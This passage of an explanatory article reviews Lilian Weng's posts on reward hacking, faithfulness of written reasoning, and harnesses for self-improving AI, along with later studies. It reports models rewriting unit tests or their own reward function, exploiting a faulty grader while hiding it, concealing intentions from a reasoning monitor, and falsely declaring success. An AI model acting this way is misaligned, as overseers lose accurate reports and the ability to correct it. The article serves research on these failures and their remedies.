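The two accounts also overlap, because OpenAI helped cause the field's turn to language models and Weng changed teams inside the company while it was happening. To separate them, we would have to compare Weng with someone who blogged about machine learning over the same years without changing jobs. If that person's subjects had also moved from RL to language models at about the same time, Weng's jobs would explain little beyond individual choices of topic, such as domain randomization.

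## Posts from November 2024 to 2026

Weng has published three posts since October 2024, and reward hacking comes up in all of them. The first is about reward hacking. In the second, she asks whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it, and in the third, she lists it among the obstacles to AI that improves itself.

### Reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2024) appeared on November 28, 2024, the month Weng left OpenAI. It takes an estimated 37 minutes to read, so she probably did much of the research while she still led Safety Systems. The subject also fits that job, since in 2023 she had mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one way her team built safe behaviour into its models, and much of the post is about what can go wrong with RLHF.

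An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is measured, without doing the intended task. Weng distinguishes two types. In the first, the agent leaves the scoring alone, but the score rewards the wrong thing. If a simulated cyclist earns points for getting closer to a goal and loses none for moving away, it may learn to ride in tiny circles around the goal. In the second, called reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring or the information that goes into it. Some researchers treat tampering as a separate problem, but Weng prefers a definition of reward hacking that includes it.

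One of her examples is a coding model that learned to change unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. If developers reward a model for every test its code passes and let it edit any file in the project, it can earn full marks either by repairing the code or by rewriting the tests to accept the broken code. Weng doesn't assign this example to either type, but it fits her description of tampering because the tests help determine the reward.

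RLHF has a subtler version of the problem. People cannot rate every answer during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Weng distinguishes between what we want from the model, what human raters with limited time approve of, and what the reward model predicts, which is the only one of the three that training optimizes.

To show how the prediction can come apart from the real goal, she describes a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for what people really want, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected a language model's answers by the small models' scores and checked the results against the large one. Let $d$ measure how far this has moved the language model's output from where it started (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). When the system simply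 generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data. The true reward rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the small model's score keeps climbing. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, for instance, the true reward peaks at 10 when $d=10$ and is back to zero at $d=20$.

The "true" reward in that experiment still came from a model. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose work Weng also covers, used human judges. After RLHF, the judges approved of a model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The judges also made more mistakes and were more likely to accept wrong answers.

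Weng wrote that most research so far had defined reward hacking or demonstrated that it exists, and she called for more work on remedies, especially for language models. Her own short review of remedies includes asking for approval of an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so that the agent's action cannot corrupt the feedback the agent receives. Another remedy is to train a detector for reward hacking. In a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, no detector scored above 60% in every environment they tested, where random guessing would score 50%.

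She also described a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained a model on easy forms of cheating, such as flattering the user. The model sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward function, a form of cheating it had not practised, but it did this undetected less than once in a thousand attempts. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues trained a model with a grader whose answer key contained wrong answers, and the model learned to exploit the fault on more than 99% of questions. Exploiting a faulty answer key is much easier than rewriting a reward function, so the two rates do not show a trend. In more than half of the later study's test environments, the model mentioned the trick in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

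### Written reasoning

Weng reported Chen's result in *Why We Think* (Weng, 2025), a survey of ways to let a language model compute for longer before it answers. She published it on May 1, 2025, about three months after the announcement of Thinking Machines Lab. John Schulman's edits connect the post to her new company, but she would probably have come across the subject in any AI job that spring. As Weng notes, OpenAI's o-series models and DeepSeek's R1 had prompted a lot of work on it.

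A Transformer does roughly two calculations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 10 billion parameters therefore does about 20 billion calculations before the first token of its answer if it answers immediately, and about 20 trillion if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first. It can also write more reasoning for a hard question than for an easy one. Weng compares this to a person who needs time to multiply 12,345 by 56,789.

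She treats the reasoning as a latent variable, a hidden step $z$ between the question $x$ and the answer $y$. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose a model reasons carefully 30% of the time and guesses hastily the rest of the time. It is right 90% of the time when it reasons carefully and 20% of the time when it guesses, so its overall probability of a right answer is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$. If training makes it reason carefully 80% of the time, that probability rises to 0.76, even though neither approach has become more accurate.

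One training method that follows from this is to have the model write many lines of reasoning and fine-tune it on those that reach the right answer. But the model then learns nothing from problems it never solves. For those problems, a 2022 method called STaR gives the model the correct answer, has it write reasoning that leads there, and trains it on that reasoning too.

Developers can also use the extra computation after training, either in parallel or in sequence. In parallel sampling, the model makes several independent attempts, and a scoring program or a majority vote picks one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, five attempts contain at least one right answer 83% of the time, although the system still has to select it. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

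In sequential revision, the model reads its previous attempt and tries to correct it. This is slower, and the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Weng cites experiments by Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) in which models did worse after checking their own work. The models needed outside feedback, such as unit test results. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that easy questions benefited most from revision alone, while hard ones often needed a mix of revision and parallel sampling. Extra thinking time could not make up for a large gap in the underlying model's ability.

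Written reasoning might also let people see why a model does something, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what led to the answer. To test this, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, a faithful explanation would mention it. Models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often than ordinary models, but not reliably.

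Baker and colleagues (2025) had one model read another's written reasoning to catch reward hacking. The monitor was good at spotting tricks such as code that exited before all the tests had run. When they made its verdict part of the reward, the model being trained cheated only a little less often and learned to hide its intentions. Weng advised developers to be very cautious about rewarding or punishing a model for its written reasoning, or to avoid it altogether, although avoiding it means giving up the most direct use of a monitor that works.

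### The harness post

*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* came out on July 4, 2026, while Weng was still at Thinking Machines Lab. A harness is the software around a model that manages its steps, tools, context, stored files and checks. Weng's June 2023 post on agents covered planning, memory and tool use. The 2026 post adds the design of the whole workflow, evaluation, permissions and records that outlast a single session.

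She picks out three design patterns. Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program. In the first pattern, workflow automation, the harness has the model plan a change, make it, time the program, read the result and try again until the program is fast enough.

The second pattern is to keep the logs and old versions in files that the model opens as needed, because they soon become too long for its context window. In 2023 Weng had described long-term memory as a separate store searched by numerical similarity. Ordinary files are simpler, and because reading and editing them is a basic skill for language models, this kind of memory improves as the models do.

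The third pattern is to start sub-agents and background jobs, for example to try several changes to the program at once. The main agent reads their logs, stops the jobs that are failing and merges the changes that worked. Weng recommends that sub-agents also write their results to files, so that the main agent can recover after an interruption.

Her forecast is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. She thinks RSI is unlikely to begin with a model directly rewriting its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. She expects AI to improve the harness first. Better harnesses would then let AI do more of the research that improves models, and better models would keep harnesses from becoming too elaborate. Eventually models may absorb much of what harnesses now do. Weng compares this to prompt engineering, where the tricks mattered less as models improved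 but people still had to specify what they wanted. She hedged the forecast in the post and again when she announced it on X, writing that it was hard to know how much RSI would rely on harnesses.

An early version of the idea is the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023). It starts with a program $I$, the improver, which uses a language model $M$ to improve the solution to some task. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve:

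$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1};\,M)$$

Here $\hat u$ is the average quality of an improver's solutions over a set of tasks. This average rose from one version to the next with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concluded that a good loop also needs a capable model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent and builds a collection of them. At each step it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the log of its own benchmark run and edits its own harness code to produce a new agent, which joins the collection if it scores well enough. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The score on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

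Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so 50% doesn't show what agents can do now. The result supports Weng's view that a system can improve a great deal without new weights. But the first harness was simple, and the final agents matched or beat hand-designed agents, so part of the gain came from catching up with existing engineering.

The survey is weaker evidence that the harness will come *first*, because Weng deliberately left out most of the work on other routes, including models that generate their own training data or keep learning after release. She covered one system, SIA, that can change either its harness or its weights, but called the evidence for it provisional, partly because its makers had compared it with weak alternatives.

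### Keeping the grader outside

A system that can edit its own harness may also be able to edit the part that grades it or limits its permissions. This is the unit-test problem again, with higher stakes. Weng compared this kind of self-editing to letting a program edit the operating system it runs on, and wrote that "all the challenges around reward hacking still remain." She recommended keeping evaluators and permission controls outside the loop, using tests the system has not seen, auditing its actions, and having humans review important decisions. She wrote that it was an open question how much of that oversight AI could take over.

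Weng also wanted people to "move up the stack, not be removed from the loop," stepping in at the right moments and at the right level of abstraction. One reason she gave was that research has no quick and reliable test of whether a result is good. She cited an experiment from early 2026 in which Trehan and Chopra had AI agents try to turn four research ideas, chosen by human experts, into finished papers. Only one attempt succeeded. The model repeatedly declared success after noisy or failed experiments.

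### How researchers used the post

That month, AINews reported that people were widely citing the post for its focus on the harness instead of on models modifying their own weights. Researchers soon cited it too.

In August, *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models could improve a harness. The paper cited Weng for the claim that harness improvement "is generally considered the first step" toward self-improvement. That is stronger than what she wrote, and a single blog post is weak evidence of general opinion. Her post is unlikely to have inspired the project, since the team calculated its costs from prices on July 10, six days after the post appeared.

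Each model in the test had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to rewrite a very basic harness for an agent that ran on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It could check its progress on 160 tasks, and the researchers scored the final version on 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

| Tasks | Starting harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Harnesses designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
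| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

The overall score is an average over five benchmarks, and the two search benchmarks account for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. The starting harness gave the agent only a command line and a way to submit its answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol built tools for searching the web and reading pages. Much of the overall gain therefore came from adding an obvious missing tool, and the small improvement in office work may better indicate how models do when the fix is less obvious. Huang and colleagues also found that many models made their best changes early and then made the harness worse. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

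In September, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) cited Weng in *RRSI* for the point that much recent progress in agents came from harnesses rather than new weights. They tested whether a harness improved on one set of tasks also works better on others. Harnesses improved with four earlier methods often did not. For office-type tasks, most of the gain disappeared on new benchmarks, and several harnesses did worse there than the one they had started from. The same month, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) listed earlier studies with similar findings. To address this, it drew tasks from five benchmarks at once, so that each change had to work for all of them.

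Xia's team instead restricted which changes the system could keep. It could make several edits per round at first but fewer later on, which made it easier to tell which edit had helped. A critic rejected any edit that contained task names or answers. Extra computing cost had to come with a large enough gain. The team also ran the original harness repeatedly to find out how much its score varied by chance, an amount $\delta$, and required every new harness $H'$ to satisfy

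$$\hat S(H')\ge S^*-\delta$$

where $\hat S(H')$ is its measured score and $S^*$ is the best score so far. If the best score is 60 and $\delta$ is 2, a new harness needs at least 58. Without a fixed reference point, the system could slip from 60 to 58.5 and then to 57, with each drop small enough to pass for chance.

With these rules, the score rose by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the coding benchmark the system had used to improve its harness. Scores also rose on benchmarks it had not used, by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.3 points on an engineering benchmark, and did not fall on any benchmark outside the training tasks. Improved harnesses can therefore help on new tasks, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified, also a coding benchmark, was less than a third of the gain on Terminal-Bench.

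The screening rules resemble what Weng had recommended, because they stay fixed while the harness changes. The critic was less independent, because Xia and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the critic, and also to write the edits. In her 2024 post, Weng described an experiment in which one model both wrote and judged essays, and its scores drifted away from human readers' scores.

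By November, the reference list of *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) included papers on self-improving harnesses for robots and on auditing agents that tamper with their harnesses. Most of the systems Weng surveyed were already public, including several from earlier in 2026, so she did not start this line of research. She contributed by organising the systems and making a forecast that others could cite.

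### Did the post lead to the job?

News that Weng was returning to OpenAI to work on RSI came about a month after the post. The post, a survey of 35 papers, may have led to the offer, but she may also have been discussing the job before she published it. No public account gives a start date for the talks with OpenAI. An existing interest in the subject could also explain both the post and the job. She had been writing about agents since 2023, and the harness post builds directly on that work.

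Her new job has not yet led to a post, but she has mentioned at least two possible subjects. In 2024 she hoped to write soon about remedies for reward hacking, and in the harness post she wrote that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training, deserved its own post.
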